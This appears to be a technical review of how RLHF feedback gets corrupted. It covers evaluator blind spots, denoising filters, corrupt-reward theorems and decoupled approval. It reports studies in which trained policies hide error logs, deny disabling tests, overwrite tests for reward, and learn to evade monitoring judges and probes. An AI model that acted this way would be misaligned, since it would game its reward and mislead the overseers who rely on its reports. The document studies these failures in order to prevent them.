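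Random noise in what evaluators see can be easier to handle than a consistent blind spot. Suppose a camera confuses tidy and untidy rooms 20% of the time, and the evaluator knows this and considers both equally common. If a tidy room is worth 10 and an untidy one 0, the evaluator values a picture of a tidy room at 8 and a picture of an untidy one at 2. This gives the learner two equations for the two unknown room values. If the camera always showed a tidy room, the learner would have only one equation. Lang and colleagues prove a general version for evaluators who update their beliefs correctly and rule nothing out in advance. If the noise can be mathematically reversed, these evaluators' choices determine the returns even when the learner doesn't know what they observed.

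### A test with known beliefs

Lang and colleagues repeated their simulations of the installation examples with a learner that knew the artificial evaluator's beliefs. They set the penalty r to 1 and compared the resulting policies with those from standard RLHF:

| Example | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief | Standard learner | Belief-aware learner | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
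| CUDA | 50% | p_H = 0.5 | Install, hide errors | Install, hide errors | Install, log errors |
| CUDA | 10% | p_H = 0.9 | Install, log errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | p_D = 0.9 | Stop | Install, default log | Install, default log |
| NumPy | 50% | p_D = 0.1 | Install, verbose log | Install, default log | Install, default log |

The standard learner never found the best behaviour, while the aware learner found it in three of the four cases. But the theory predicts ambiguity in both CUDA cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute the one success there to luck, so only the NumPy results are evidence that knowing the evaluator's beliefs is enough. All ten training runs in each setting led to the same policy, so the luck was probably in which compatible return function the fitting procedure tended to find.

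Knowing the evaluator's blind spots can also lead to a worse policy. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, some return functions that fit all the feedback lead to policies even worse than the one standard RLHF would choose.

Developers might miss an improvement if they measured it by approval. In the CUDA case with a 10% chance of success, the suspicious evaluator rates the standard learner's policy above stopping, so a trial based on ratings would favour the worse policy.

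### If the belief model is slightly wrong

Nobody will know an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues show that small mistakes need not matter, provided that the true beliefs leave no return ambiguity. If the learner's version of B differs from the true one by at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, then

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q.

The bars denote the overall size of a list, and Q depends on the true beliefs and the possible returns. The same bound applies to the error in every policy's value, so if a learner picks the best policy according to G̃, that policy's true value is below the optimum by at most twice the bound.

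Q can be very large when different observations lead the evaluator to nearly the same belief. Suppose the coding agent sometimes leaves a second type of log, in which the tests pass unusually fast. Assume that speed itself has no value. If the evaluator then considers a fix and a disabled test equally likely, this log appears to be worth −5, and the learner gets a second equation:

0.5F + 0.5D = −5.

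Together, the two equations have only one solution, F = 10 and D = −20. The table shows what happens if the learner is wrong about the evaluator's belief after the second log, but right about the first:

| Evaluator's belief in a real fix | Learner's assumption | Inferred F | Inferred D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10 | −20 |
| 50% | 60% | 13 | −32 |
| 75% | 75% | 10 | −20 |
| 75% | 85% | −2 | 28 |

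When the evaluator's belief is 50%, an error of ten percentage points exaggerates the values, but the learner still recommends fixing the fault. When the belief is 75%, close to the 80% after the ordinary log, an error of the same size makes the learner recommend disabling the test. The theorem's guarantee covers only much smaller errors, up to about 1.4 percentage points when the belief is 50% and about 0.03 when it is 75%.

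Researchers cannot determine an evaluator's beliefs and values from the same choices alone, because different combinations can produce the same apparent value. For example, if a real fix is worth 10, an apparent value of 4 fits an evaluator who is 80% sure the fix is real and values a disabled test at −20, but it also fits one who is 50% sure and values a disabled test at −2. To tell these evaluators apart, researchers need an assumption about their beliefs, or a measurement of them, that doesn't come from the choices.

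### Beliefs about features

A complete table of the evaluator's beliefs is unrealistic. Lang and Forré's *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* describes evaluators who judge work by its features, such as whether code is valid or simple. The value of a piece of work is the sum of its feature strengths, each weighted by how much the evaluator cares about that feature. The evaluator's rating uses the strengths they believe are present, which may differ from the true ones.

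A learner that knows what the evaluator believed had happened can interpret the feedback as a judgment of that. In the robot-hand experiment, evaluators approved because they believed the hand had grasped the object. Their approval is good evidence that they value grasping, so the learner can reward grasping instead of blocking the camera.

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, the evaluator overlooks a security vulnerability in a piece of code. If no other code in the data has a vulnerability, the ratings contain no information about how much the evaluator dislikes vulnerabilities, and a reward function that gives higher reward to vulnerable code would fit the feedback perfectly. One piece of code in which the evaluator notices the vulnerability can supply this information. If that code is rated −8, and the vulnerable code that the evaluator thought was merely valid is rated 2, the difference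 shows that a vulnerability is worth −10, so the learner can correct the second rating to −8.

The evaluator still misjudges that piece of code, but this no longer misleads the learner. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the ratings leave no return ambiguity. This holds whenever the learner can build the true features of every possible behaviour by combining the features that evaluators believed they saw. Evaluators can therefore make many mistakes without creating ambiguity, as long as the learner knows about those mistakes and evaluators recognise each important feature often enough elsewhere.

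Developers also don't have a list of the features an evaluator uses. Lang and Forré show that developers don't need the exact list if their own model covers the evaluator's, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of true and apparent returns that the evaluator's model allows. For example, an evaluator may care only about "bugs" while the developers' model lists crashes and wrong outputs separately. The developers' model can cover the evaluator's if adding the two gives the evaluator's notion of a bug, both in reality and in the evaluator's beliefs.

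If a covering model is also complete, the learner infers the correct returns without knowing the evaluator's actual features. However, a model with more features is more likely to cover the evaluator's but less likely to be complete, because it leaves at least as much ambiguity as the evaluator's own model and may need much more varied feedback.

Lang and Forré propose taking the features from large pretrained models. They base their hope on sparse autoencoders, which convert a network's internal numbers into features that people can often interpret. If weighted sums of a network's features can express human concepts, the network might supply a covering model. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show that any existing network covers a real evaluator's beliefs.

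### Asking the system what happened

The agent may have the missing information. Because it ran the commands, its internal state may show whether it made a real fix or disabled a test, even though the log does not. Getting a system to reveal such information is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out in 2021. If a method for doing this worked reliably, evaluators could ask about everything that mattered to them and would be closer to full observation.

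Asking the agent whether it disabled the test and showing the evaluator its answer only adds another line to the log. If the evaluator believes the answer, an agent that disabled the test earns −20 by admitting it and 10 by denying it. Training will therefore favour denial for the same reason that it favoured hiding error messages.

Developers could reward a system's answers about its work separately from the work itself, and only in cases that evaluators can check. This removes the direct gain from lying about a particular job, but leaves two ways to score well. The system can answer from its information about what happened, or predict what a person would conclude from the available evidence. The two methods agree whenever the evidence is accurate. If the evidence misleads evaluators in 3 of 100 cases they thought they had checked, accurate answers score 97 and predictions score 100. Even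 without such mistakes, developers could not tell from the scores which method the system had learned, and the methods give different answers in exactly the cases where evaluators need help.

Another obstacle, as Lang and colleagues point out, is that evaluators would need to understand a model's beliefs and translate its concepts into their own. A network may represent the state of a program in a way that has no simple counterpart in human terms.

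Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved in 2024. Lang and Forré's 2025 proposal is relevant to the translation problem but does not include a working system. Wu and Tang's 2026 shortcut score is more concrete because it uses a model's activations instead of its answers. Wu and Tang could check the score because they had other ways to identify tampering. For facts that nobody can check, researchers would need some other reason to trust a score based on activations.

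### When a helpful assistant hides information

If developers who know about these blind spots penalised every policy that withholds information, they would also penalise some useful behaviour, as *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows. In the paper's model, a person and an assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function, and each may see only part of the situation. An assistant's action interferes with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the reward while giving the person strictly more information.

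An assistant that knows nothing the person doesn't know never needs to interfere with what the person observes. Suppose an assistant installs software, and the installation succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment that yields 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment yields −0.5 on average, so the person does better not to run it. With a log, the person runs it only after a successful installation and gains 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log reveals its failures.

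The conclusion changes if the assistant has private information and no way to state it. In one example, a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant can tell which ones are compatible with the other software. If two of eight available versions are compatible, a person who picks at random from the full list succeeds 25% of the time. If the assistant lists only the compatible versions, the person always succeeds.

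Removing a version, taken on its own, withholds information. But if the person knows the assistant's rule, they can tell from the shorter list which versions are compatible, which they couldn't tell from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal solution in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere in this broader sense. Interfering actions are also unnecessary if the assistant can send the person unlimited information without using either one's time or effort, but real messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

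An assistant may also interfere to learn what the person wants. Suppose someone is choosing between two computers that both specialise in ordinary processing. The assistant could make one of them look like a graphics machine, watch which one the person chooses, and use that choice to guide later decisions. This is harder to defend than shortening a list, because it shows the person something false. The assistant doesn't need to do this if the person can state the preference, though it may face so many decisions that asking each time would be a burden.

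The third reason is that people make mistakes. In an example with two command options, the worse one is worth 0 and the better one either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short help page identifies the better option, and a long one also gives its exact value. With the standard choice model and β = 1, the short page leads to an average reward of about 3.93 and the long page to 3.86. The long page does worse because people who learn that the difference is only 1 choose wrongly 27% of the time. The short page's advantage is small and depends on the assumption that people err more when less is at stake. Emmons and colleagues did not test it on human subjects.

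In one simulation, a person chose among five products. The person and the assistant each knew about different attributes, and the assistant could hide products. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only did harm. The more it knew, the more products it was worth hiding, until losing the person's own information outweighed the benefit. When the simulated person chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the five products and in effect made the choice itself.

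These assistants maximise the true reward, whereas a policy trained with RLHF maximises apparent reward. Both may produce the same shortened log, so an evaluator can't tell from an omission alone which reward the policy maximises. Emmons and colleagues describe the assistants' behaviour as interference rather than deception because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate, though less certain, beliefs. During training, an evaluator would also have to know how the policy changes. For deployed systems, they suggest telling users when interference occurs and letting them override it. In the CUDA example, the assistant could say that it has hidden six incompatible versions and offer to show them. The user would still benefit from the shorter list and could check the assistant's judgement.

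## Why filtering and denoising do not remove corruption the policy causes

Developers rarely know enough to model what evaluators see and believe. A simpler response to bad feedback is denoising, which means removing, reweighting or statistically correcting the labels that are probably wrong. Denoising works well against many random mistakes, but it often fails against corruption that the policy causes, because the policy can change how many errors there are, which responses they favour, and which records exist.

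### How denoising works

A filter flags labels that seem out of place. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) describes a leading filter, RIME, which compares each human preference with the reward model's prediction. If the reward model gave clip A a 95% chance of being preferred and the evaluator chose clip B, the label is very surprising, and RIME may flip it. In a related method, three reward models select trustworthy labels for one another.

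Correction keeps every label but adjusts the reward. Developers who know a checker's false positive rate ρ⁺ and false negative rate ρ⁻ can invert the earlier error-rate formula and replace each observed reward r with (r − ρ⁺)/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻), which equals the true reward on average.

Developers can also combine several raters, hoping that they make different mistakes. If three raters each err 10% of the time, independently, at least two of them are wrong at once only 2.8% of the time.

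Methods for worst-case corruption assume a limit on how many labels are wrong, but nothing about which ones. They restrict each label's influence so that this number of errors can't change the result very much.

### Premises that the policy can break

Each of these techniques assumes at least one of four things: that wrong labels make up a limited share of the data, that developers know the error rates or can measure them, that raters err independently or some labels are certain to be right, or that the data keep the same distribution after someone has measured the errors.

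In the earlier model of a rare trigger, 1% of outputs contained the trigger and wrongly passed at the start. By the third step, that share reaches about 8%, which is too high for a method that tolerates up to 5% wrong labels.

A filter that relies on the reward model can even remove correct labels. Suppose the reward model has learned to give a flattering answer a 95% chance of beating an honest one. If a rater correctly prefers the honest answer, the model gives that label only a 5% chance, so the filter would discard or flip it.

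A more basic limitation is that correction with one pair of error rates for all responses cannot change which policy scores highest, because the corrected reward is an increasing linear function of the observed reward. In the trigger model, the checker initially has a false positive rate of 1.4% and makes no other errors. Before correction, a response with the trigger earns 1 and an honest attempt earns 0.30 on average. Correction lowers the honest average to 0.29 and leaves the trigger response at 1. The group-based update rule described earlier would calculate exactly the same advantages with or without correction.

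Measuring the rates again later in training doesn't help either, because developers would need separate rates for responses with and without the trigger, and they can't measure those unless they already know about the trigger.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) used this kind of correction to train agents that operate desktop software. They measured the evaluator's error rates on separate tasks before training. They point out that an agent will reach different screens as it improves, and that the evaluator's error rates may be different on those screens.

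Majority voting can make an exploit more reliable. If a convincing false proof fools each of three independent raters 90% of the time, it fools a majority 97% of the time. Raters with unrelated blind spots are safer, but they only make exploits rarer. If each of three raters always misjudges an independently chosen 1% of possible responses, about 0.03% of responses fool a majority, and a policy that finds one of them can use it every time.

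### Records that the policy keeps from existing

Denoising can only work on records that exist. Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs, 300 of them badly, and handles its logs so that records remain for all 700 good jobs but only 30 of the bad ones. Evaluators label all 730 records correctly, so a filter has no wrong labels to find. The failure rate still appears to be about 4% when it is really 30%.

Statisticians describe such data as missing not at random, because whether a record exists depends on what it would have contained. If developers knew that only one bad job in ten leaves a record, they could multiply the 30 bad records by ten to recover the true figure, but they cannot estimate that proportion from the records alone. If the agent stops leaving any record of bad jobs, this correction becomes impossible because there are no bad records to multiply.

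Some of the policies described earlier do this, such as the agent that discards error messages and the one that avoids the user who would correct its reward function.

Everitt and colleagues point out a related problem in ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. If the reward observed in a state is higher than the true reward, observations from other states never reveal the error. An agent that stays in that state also stops gathering evidence about other states.

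Developers can at least detect missing records if something outside the agent's control counts the jobs. With 1,000 jobs and 730 records, they know 270 are missing, but they still have to decide how to score the jobs without records. Scoring them all as failures removes the reward for hiding bad work, but it also penalises good jobs whose logs were lost by accident. As in the installation examples, it can also push the agent to spend effort proving that it did nothing wrong.

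### A world and its mirror image

A cleverer filter would not solve the problem by itself. Everitt and colleagues proved that every method needs some assumption about the corruption. Their model, the corrupt reward MDP, extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning. It consists of:

- a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1;
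- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a true reward function r\*(s);
- a corruption function C(s, x), which gives the observed reward in state s when the true reward is x.

The agent sees its state and the observed reward r(s) = C(s, r\*(s)). It can choose each action using everything it has seen so far, so its policy can include any filter or correction. Its regret is the true reward it loses over t steps compared with the best policy for the world it is in.

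If the agent cannot rule out any possible true reward function or corruption function, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have. Everitt and colleagues call this result a no-free-lunch theorem, after similar results about optimisation.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. The mirror world has the same states, actions and transitions, but its true reward is 1 − r\*(s) and its corruption function is C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x). The observed reward in the mirror world is therefore

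C⁻(s, 1 − r\*(s)) = C(s, r\*(s)),

which is the same as in the original. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it expects to collect a true reward of G over t steps in the original world, it expects t − G in the mirror world.

Let M and m be the largest and smallest totals that any policy can expect in the original world. The largest total in the mirror world is then t − m, and the agent's regrets are:

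- original world: M − G
- mirror world: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. The largest regret a policy can have in a world is M − m. Applying the argument to the world where M − m is greatest completes the proof.

Suppose the robot from the earlier example has 100 steps to spend in the shower or baking cakes. It observes a reward of 1 per step in the shower and 0.8 per step for baking. In one possible world, the reading for baking is correct and the shower is worth 0. In the mirror world, the shower is worth 1 and baking is worth 0.2. A robot that only bakes loses nothing in the first world but loses 80 in the mirror world, and a robot that only showers does the reverse. A robot that divides its time equally loses 40 in either world. No way of processing the observations can guarantee a loss below 40.

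Everitt and colleagues did not find the result surprising, because the theorem allows any relation between observed and true reward. The theorem also applies to errors the policy does not cause. For instance, no one can distinguish a checker that reverses every verdict from a perfect one by its verdicts alone. In practice, developers can rule out such a reversal by marking a few hundred responses themselves. A sample like this is enough when verdicts flip at random, but if the errors depend on the response, the policy can move towards responses that the sample did not include.

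### Two misleading states are enough

Limiting the amount of corruption does not necessarily help. Everitt and colleagues next assumed that the designers have made some states safe and that at most q of the remaining states are corrupt. They also assumed an easy environment, where the agent can reach any state from any other, it can stay where it is, and high rewards are common. For example, at least half of the states not guaranteed safe have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

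Two idealised agents each start with a probability for every possible world and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule. One maximises the observed reward it expects. The other maximises the true reward it expects and uses observed rewards only as evidence. Both can suffer an average loss per step of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. This is close to the worst possible loss, and two corrupt states are enough to cause it.

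Suppose there are ten such states, with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and every safe state is worth 0.1. After visiting all of them, the agent that maximises true reward settles on the state that seems best given its beliefs, say the one with an observed reward of 1. The same observations fit a world where that state is really worth 0.1 and the state with an observed reward of 0.1 is worth 1. In that world only two readings are wrong, but the agent stays in the wrong state and loses 0.9 at every step. With 100 such states and rewards from 0.01 to 1, 2% of the readings would be wrong and the loss would rise to 0.99 per step.

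The limit doesn't protect the agent because it restricts how many states are misleading, not how often the agent visits them. A checker that errs on a random 2% of judgements usually does little harm. Here, 2% of the states are misleading, but the agent spends all its time in one of them, so every reward it receives is wrong.

The theorem describes a worst case. If such worlds are rare and the agent's initial probabilities reflect this, the agent will do well on average, but it still can't discover from its observations that it is in one of them. Everitt and colleagues show that agents can do better if they have other information about a state's reward or choose randomly among many promising states, though both remedies require further assumptions.

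### Accurate labels that teach a bias

A policy can corrupt a reward model even when the labelers make almost no mistakes. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B to give two kinds of response when a prompt contained the phrase "can you". One kind was accurate and safe and mentioned "AI", an irrelevant feature, while the other was unhelpful or harmful and didn't mention it.

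GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the model's responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the best and worst response from each set. Only the preferred response mentioned AI in 41% of these pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.1%. When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword 79% of the time, so it did not favour the keyword itself. Twenty human participants compared responses to 1,000 prompts with similar results. Only the preferred response mentioned AI in 36% of their pairs, and only the rejected one did in 1.3%.

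The evaluators correctly chose the better answers, but their labels did not record why. The reward model then scored the response with the keyword higher in 77% of new pairs with similar content, and reinforcement learning raised the share of responses with the keyword from 19% to 100%. Filtering out wrong labels would remove little. The error arises when the reward model generalises from the labels, and it depends on the policy because the policy wrote the responses.

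Hahm and colleagues tried three reward models that other researchers had designed to resist exploitation. WARM averages the weights of several reward models trained with different settings. RRM adds artificial comparisons to help separate quality from irrelevant features. InfoRM limits how much information about a response the reward model can use, so that it has to discard irrelevant details. The table shows the highest values that each reached during reinforcement learning. The win rate is the policy's average score in comparisons with the starting policy, so 50% means no improvement:

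| Reward model | Responses with the keyword | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | above 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

InfoRM limited the growth in the keyword's share most, but the share still roughly tripled. The win rate of its policy also exceeded 50% by only about a third as much as with WARM.

The researchers also repeated the loop, collecting new comparisons from the trained policy and retraining the reward model each time. In the second and third rounds, the keyword spread as fast as before. By the fifth round it spread much more slowly, because nearly all the new responses contained it and it was no longer associated with better answers in the comparisons. Quality also improved more slowly in that round.

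Independent reward models did not prevent the bias either. Hahm and colleagues used four public reward models, all of which gave higher scores to responses without the keyword when the content was similar. When these models were used to pick the best of several responses, the keyword still became more common as the number of candidates increased. The better answers happened to contain the keyword, so the bias could grow without any error by the reward model.

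Part of the trade-off between bias and quality comes from the experimental design. The policy had learned to give few good answers without the keyword, so any method that suppressed the keyword also suppressed good answers. When Hahm and colleagues made the responses with the keyword only slightly better than the others, picking the best of 16 responses raised the share containing the keyword from 11% to 33%. When they removed the difference in quality, the share did not rise. They do not settle whether ordinary training produces such links between quality and an unwanted feature.

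They also proposed a detector that samples many responses to one prompt and checks whether the responses form two distinct clusters, one with higher rewards than the other. The detector found affected prompts more often than chance would, but its false positive rate was 56%, so filtering with it would discard more than half of the unaffected prompts.

### Errors that follow features of the behaviour

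Li and colleagues tested RIME on label errors that depend on the behaviour being judged. In their main experiments, a program compared the movements of simulated robots by their true returns, and the researchers flipped between 10% and 40% of its answers. These are the average final returns when they flipped 30%:

| Answers that the researchers flipped | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
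| Random ones | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Mainly pairs with very different joint forces | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs where the reward model was least certain | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar movements and an uncertain reward model | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Each figure is an average of five runs that differed considerably, so only the larger gaps mean much. The clearest gap is on HalfCheetah, where the return falls from 473 to 182 when the errors occur in pairs the reward model is uncertain about. RIME depends on wrong labels being unlikely under the reward model. If the model gives one clip a 55% chance of winning, both labels are about equally likely, so the filter has little basis for identifying the wrong one.

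Errors with a pattern are not always harder to handle than random ones. RIME did better on Walker when the errors involved large differences in joint forces than when they were random. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME could detect the pattern. In a pole-balancing task, a small vision-language model got 46% of comparisons wrong, but the agent still learned fairly well, whereas random errors at the same rate made learning fail completely. The model's mistakes were mostly on images that looked almost the same, so they did little to distort the learned reward.

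Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that do not denoise. At least one of these beat RIME in 94% of the HalfCheetah settings, 63% of the Walker settings and 56% of the Quadruped settings. If all four methods were equally good, this would happen in about 75% of settings, so only the HalfCheetah result counts clearly against RIME.

In these experiments, the researchers or the teacher models determined which labels were wrong, so the policy did not cause the errors or learn to exploit them in settings built to allow it. The results are therefore evidence about how filters respond to patterns of error. When the policy causes the errors, training favours the patterns that get through the filter.

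### Methods built for the worst case

A defender of denoising could reply that these are weak filters. Other methods have mathematical guarantees against an adversary who sees each label and decides whether to flip it. Such an adversary could produce any set of wrong labels that a policy could cause, so the guarantees should cover induced corruption too.

Filtering and denoising do remove corruption the policy causes, provided that the number of errors stays within a limit. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) considers a learner that acts for K episodes and, after each one, receives a single label comparing its behaviour with a fixed reference. An adversary may flip up to C labels, and the learner knows C in advance. The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons that involve poorly understood features, where one wrong label could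 do the most damage.

If the aim is the best average reward, and the learner knows how its actions affect the environment, the total loss is at most of the order

(d/κ)√K + dC/κ,

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here d is the number of features that determine the reward, and κ is the lowest sensitivity of the evaluator's choices to a difference in value. Dividing by K gives the loss per episode. The first term then shrinks as K grows, while the second becomes d/κ times the share of flipped labels, C/K.

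A fixed number of flips therefore matters less over time, but a constant share continues to matter. With d = 10 and κ = 0.2, flipping 1% of the labels adds 0.5 to the bound on the loss per episode, and flipping 4% adds 2. If returns lie between −1 and 1, no policy can lose more than 2 per episode, so at 4% the bound no longer limits the loss. The formula leaves out constants, so these figures only illustrate the scale.

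The guarantee is even weaker when developers care about rare bad outcomes. Ni and Lai's full result concerns the average return in the worst fraction α of cases and multiplies the corruption term by 1/α, which is 20 for the worst 5% of cases.

In Ni and Lai's model, the limit C on the number of wrong labels holds whatever the learner does. But if a rater wrongly prefers any behaviour with a certain feature, the number of wrong labels depends on how often the policy's behaviour has that feature. If it does in every episode, C may have to be as large as K, which makes the guarantee vacuous. Supplying a larger C in advance doesn't help, because the bound grows with C.

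There is reason to expect a large loss here, although the weak bound alone does not prove it. A rater who consistently overrates a feature may give the same labels as an accurate rater who values that feature, so a learner that sees only the labels cannot tell whether to correct them. The learner faces the same difficulty in the mirror worlds.

Worst-case methods are better suited to a fixed dataset, because a policy cannot add errors to data that people collected before its training began. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an arbitrary fraction ε of an existing preference dataset is corrupt. Its guarantees limit how far the learned policies are from an equilibrium, where no agent would gain by changing only its own policy, but they still weaken as ε grows. If the uncorrupted data cover every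 relevant policy well, the limit on this distance grows almost in proportion to ε. With weaker coverage it grows in proportion to √ε, so it doubles when ε rises from 1% to 4%.

Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the procedures behind both results require too much computation to be practical. They offer a faster one that aims for a weaker kind of equilibrium. A fixed dataset's protection ends when developers collect new comparisons from the trained policy, as they usually do in RLHF, because the policy can then influence the share of errors in the next dataset.

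### When the detector's verdict becomes part of the reward

Developers could also build a detector for exploitation and penalise whatever it flags. Wong, Engels and Nanda tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) by training Qwen3-4B on programming problems. As in Wu and Tang's experiment, the model could overwrite the tests that determined its reward. One detector was a probe, a small network that reads the model's activations. The other was a judge, a much larger language model that reads its responses. With either detector, most of the ten training runs still ended with a policy that overwrote the tests.

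The detectors' accuracy before training did not explain this failure. Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors by taking the correct verdict and reversing it at random in 10% or 30% of cases. These performed as well as or better than real detectors of similar or higher accuracy, because their mistakes had no pattern for the policy to learn.

The rewards were the same as in Wu and Tang's experiment, with 3.5 for a successful overwrite and a penalty of 3. At these values, a steady 90% accuracy can be enough to make honest attempts the better choice. If the detector catches 90% of overwrites, they earn 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt with a 35% success rate and a 10% chance of a wrongful penalty earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.3 = 1.25. But if the policy finds a kind of overwrite that the detector catches only half the time, overwriting earns 2.0 on average, which is again more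 than an honest attempt.

The policies learned to evade the judge, mainly by making the overwritten tests look legitimate. Wong and colleagues then had three other judges assess responses from some of these runs. The judge used in training lost 43% of its accuracy, and the other three, which the policies had never encountered, lost 30% to 34%. These judges would therefore have shared many errors if used as a panel.

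The policies trained against Wong and colleagues' probe first exploited gaps that had existed from the start. Later, their activations also changed so that the same behaviour received a lower score. This suggests that training against Wu and Tang's shortcut score could also have made that score less informative, although the probe worked differently.

They also tried filtering flagged responses out of the training data instead of penalising them. This prevented the change in activations but didn't stop policies from exploiting the probe's existing gaps, and it didn't help with the judge. A filter doesn't change the reward for cases it misses. If it catches 90 of 100 overwrites, the other ten still receive full reward, and training reinforces whatever they have in common.

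Stronger penalties suppressed overwriting more, but with probes they also tended to increase evasion. When Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the detector's score, 40% of the runs degenerated into incorrect answers that passed the detector.

### Where filtering helps

Denoising remains useful against errors that the policy doesn't control. Sumyk and Kosovan trained a separate policy for each of three operating systems, and their corrected reward raised success rates by an average of 5.1 percentage points over the uncorrected reward. The correction cannot change which policy scores highest on a given system, so the gain may come from how it rescales rewards during training. For example, an apparent failure earns a negative reward instead of zero. Sumyk and Kosovan note that reward scale can affect their training algorithm in practice.

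Removing only some of the harmful data before training could be enough to stop a bias from spreading, if developers know what to look for. Hahm and colleagues mixed comparisons that linked the keyword to quality into an ordinary dataset. The bias spread when these comparisons made up 5% of the data, but apparently not when they made up 3%.

Detectors can also help during training when developers design the rest of the task with them in mind. Wong and colleagues made their detectors flag more responses and gave the policy easier problems. When the detector was a judge, they also used a more capable one, and when it was a probe, they dropped the responses it flagged. They tested these changes on two other tasks. In the first, the policy answered medical questions and could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The improved judge reduced this agreement by 23 percentage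 points, to the level reached when training offered no reward for it, without making the answers less accurate. In the second, the policy wrote biographies and could score higher by inventing details. The improved judge reduced these inventions by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced them by only 9.

When Wong and colleagues made the programming problems easier, without using a detector, the share of runs that ended in overwriting fell from 100% to 60%. This agrees with Wu and Tang's finding that scarce honest reward encourages tampering.

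Developers can also use a detector to monitor training without letting it change the rewards or the data. Training then does not directly reward evading the detector, so the detector is more likely to stay accurate. However, if developers repeatedly discard flagged policies and keep the rest, they still select to some extent for policies that the detector misses.

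## Methods that weaken the link between behaviour and error

Denoising starts from feedback that the policy may already have influenced. Developers can instead collect feedback in a way that gives the policy less reward for influencing it, or optimise the feedback less aggressively. Neither approach requires identifying the wrong labels, but each depends on an assumption about how errors arise.

### Judging an action that the agent did not take

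In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action that tampers with the score is itself reinforced by the tampered score. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, break this connection by having the policy draw two actions independently in each state. The agent executes one, a, and submits the other, k, to an evaluator, who scores how good it would be to take k. Training then uses that score to change the probability of k.

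If the agent described each action and waited for a score before acting, the action could not corrupt its own score, because the evaluator would already have given that score. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without making the agent wait.

Let δ(s, k) be the evaluator's approval of k in state s. The executed action leads to a new state s′, which adds an amount c(s′) to whatever score the agent receives. Training moves the policy's parameters in the direction that makes k more likely, written ∇log π(k | s), multiplied by the observed score. The average update is

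E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] · E[∇log π(k | s)].

The last term is a product of two averages because s′ depends on a, and the policy draws a and k independently. The second average equals the sum of the changes in all the actions' probabilities, which is zero because probabilities always add up to one. The corruption therefore drops out, leaving the same average update as accurate approval would give.

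Suppose an honest action is worth 1 and tampering is worth 0, but executing the tampering adds 5 to any score. The policy currently tampers 10% of the time.

| | Honest action | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| True worth | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary score | 1 | 5 |
| Average decoupled score | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Ordinary scoring makes tampering look better than the honest action by 4. With decoupled approval, the executed action has a 10% chance of adding 5 to the score, whichever action the evaluator is judging. This raises the average score of both actions by 0.5, so the honest action stays ahead by 1, the true difference.

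Individual scores are still noisy. The honest action usually scores 1 but scores 6 one time in ten. This noise no longer depends on the action being judged, so it slows learning without changing its direction, much as random flips do.

### When the proposal misleads the judge

The cancellation fails if the proposal itself misleads the evaluator. Suppose the description of the tampering action makes it sound like routine maintenance, and the evaluator scores it 3 instead of 0. The decoupled averages are then 1.5 for honesty and 3.5 for tampering. The error now depends on k, so drawing a independently of k does not remove it.

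Decoupled approval therefore cannot remedy most of the persuasion described earlier, because a chatbot's response is both the proposal and the action. A rater has to read a flattering answer to score it, and sending the user a different answer would not undo the flattery's effect on the rater.

The derivation also requires the executed action to shift all scores equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this requirement too strong for many real settings, because an action may raise only the scores for proposals of that same action. If tampering adds 5 only when the evaluator is judging tampering, its decoupled average is 0.5, compared with 1 for honesty. Tampering's average exceeds honesty's once the policy tampers more than 20% of the time. They suspect that their method can tolerate such actions if they are rare enough, but did not prove it.

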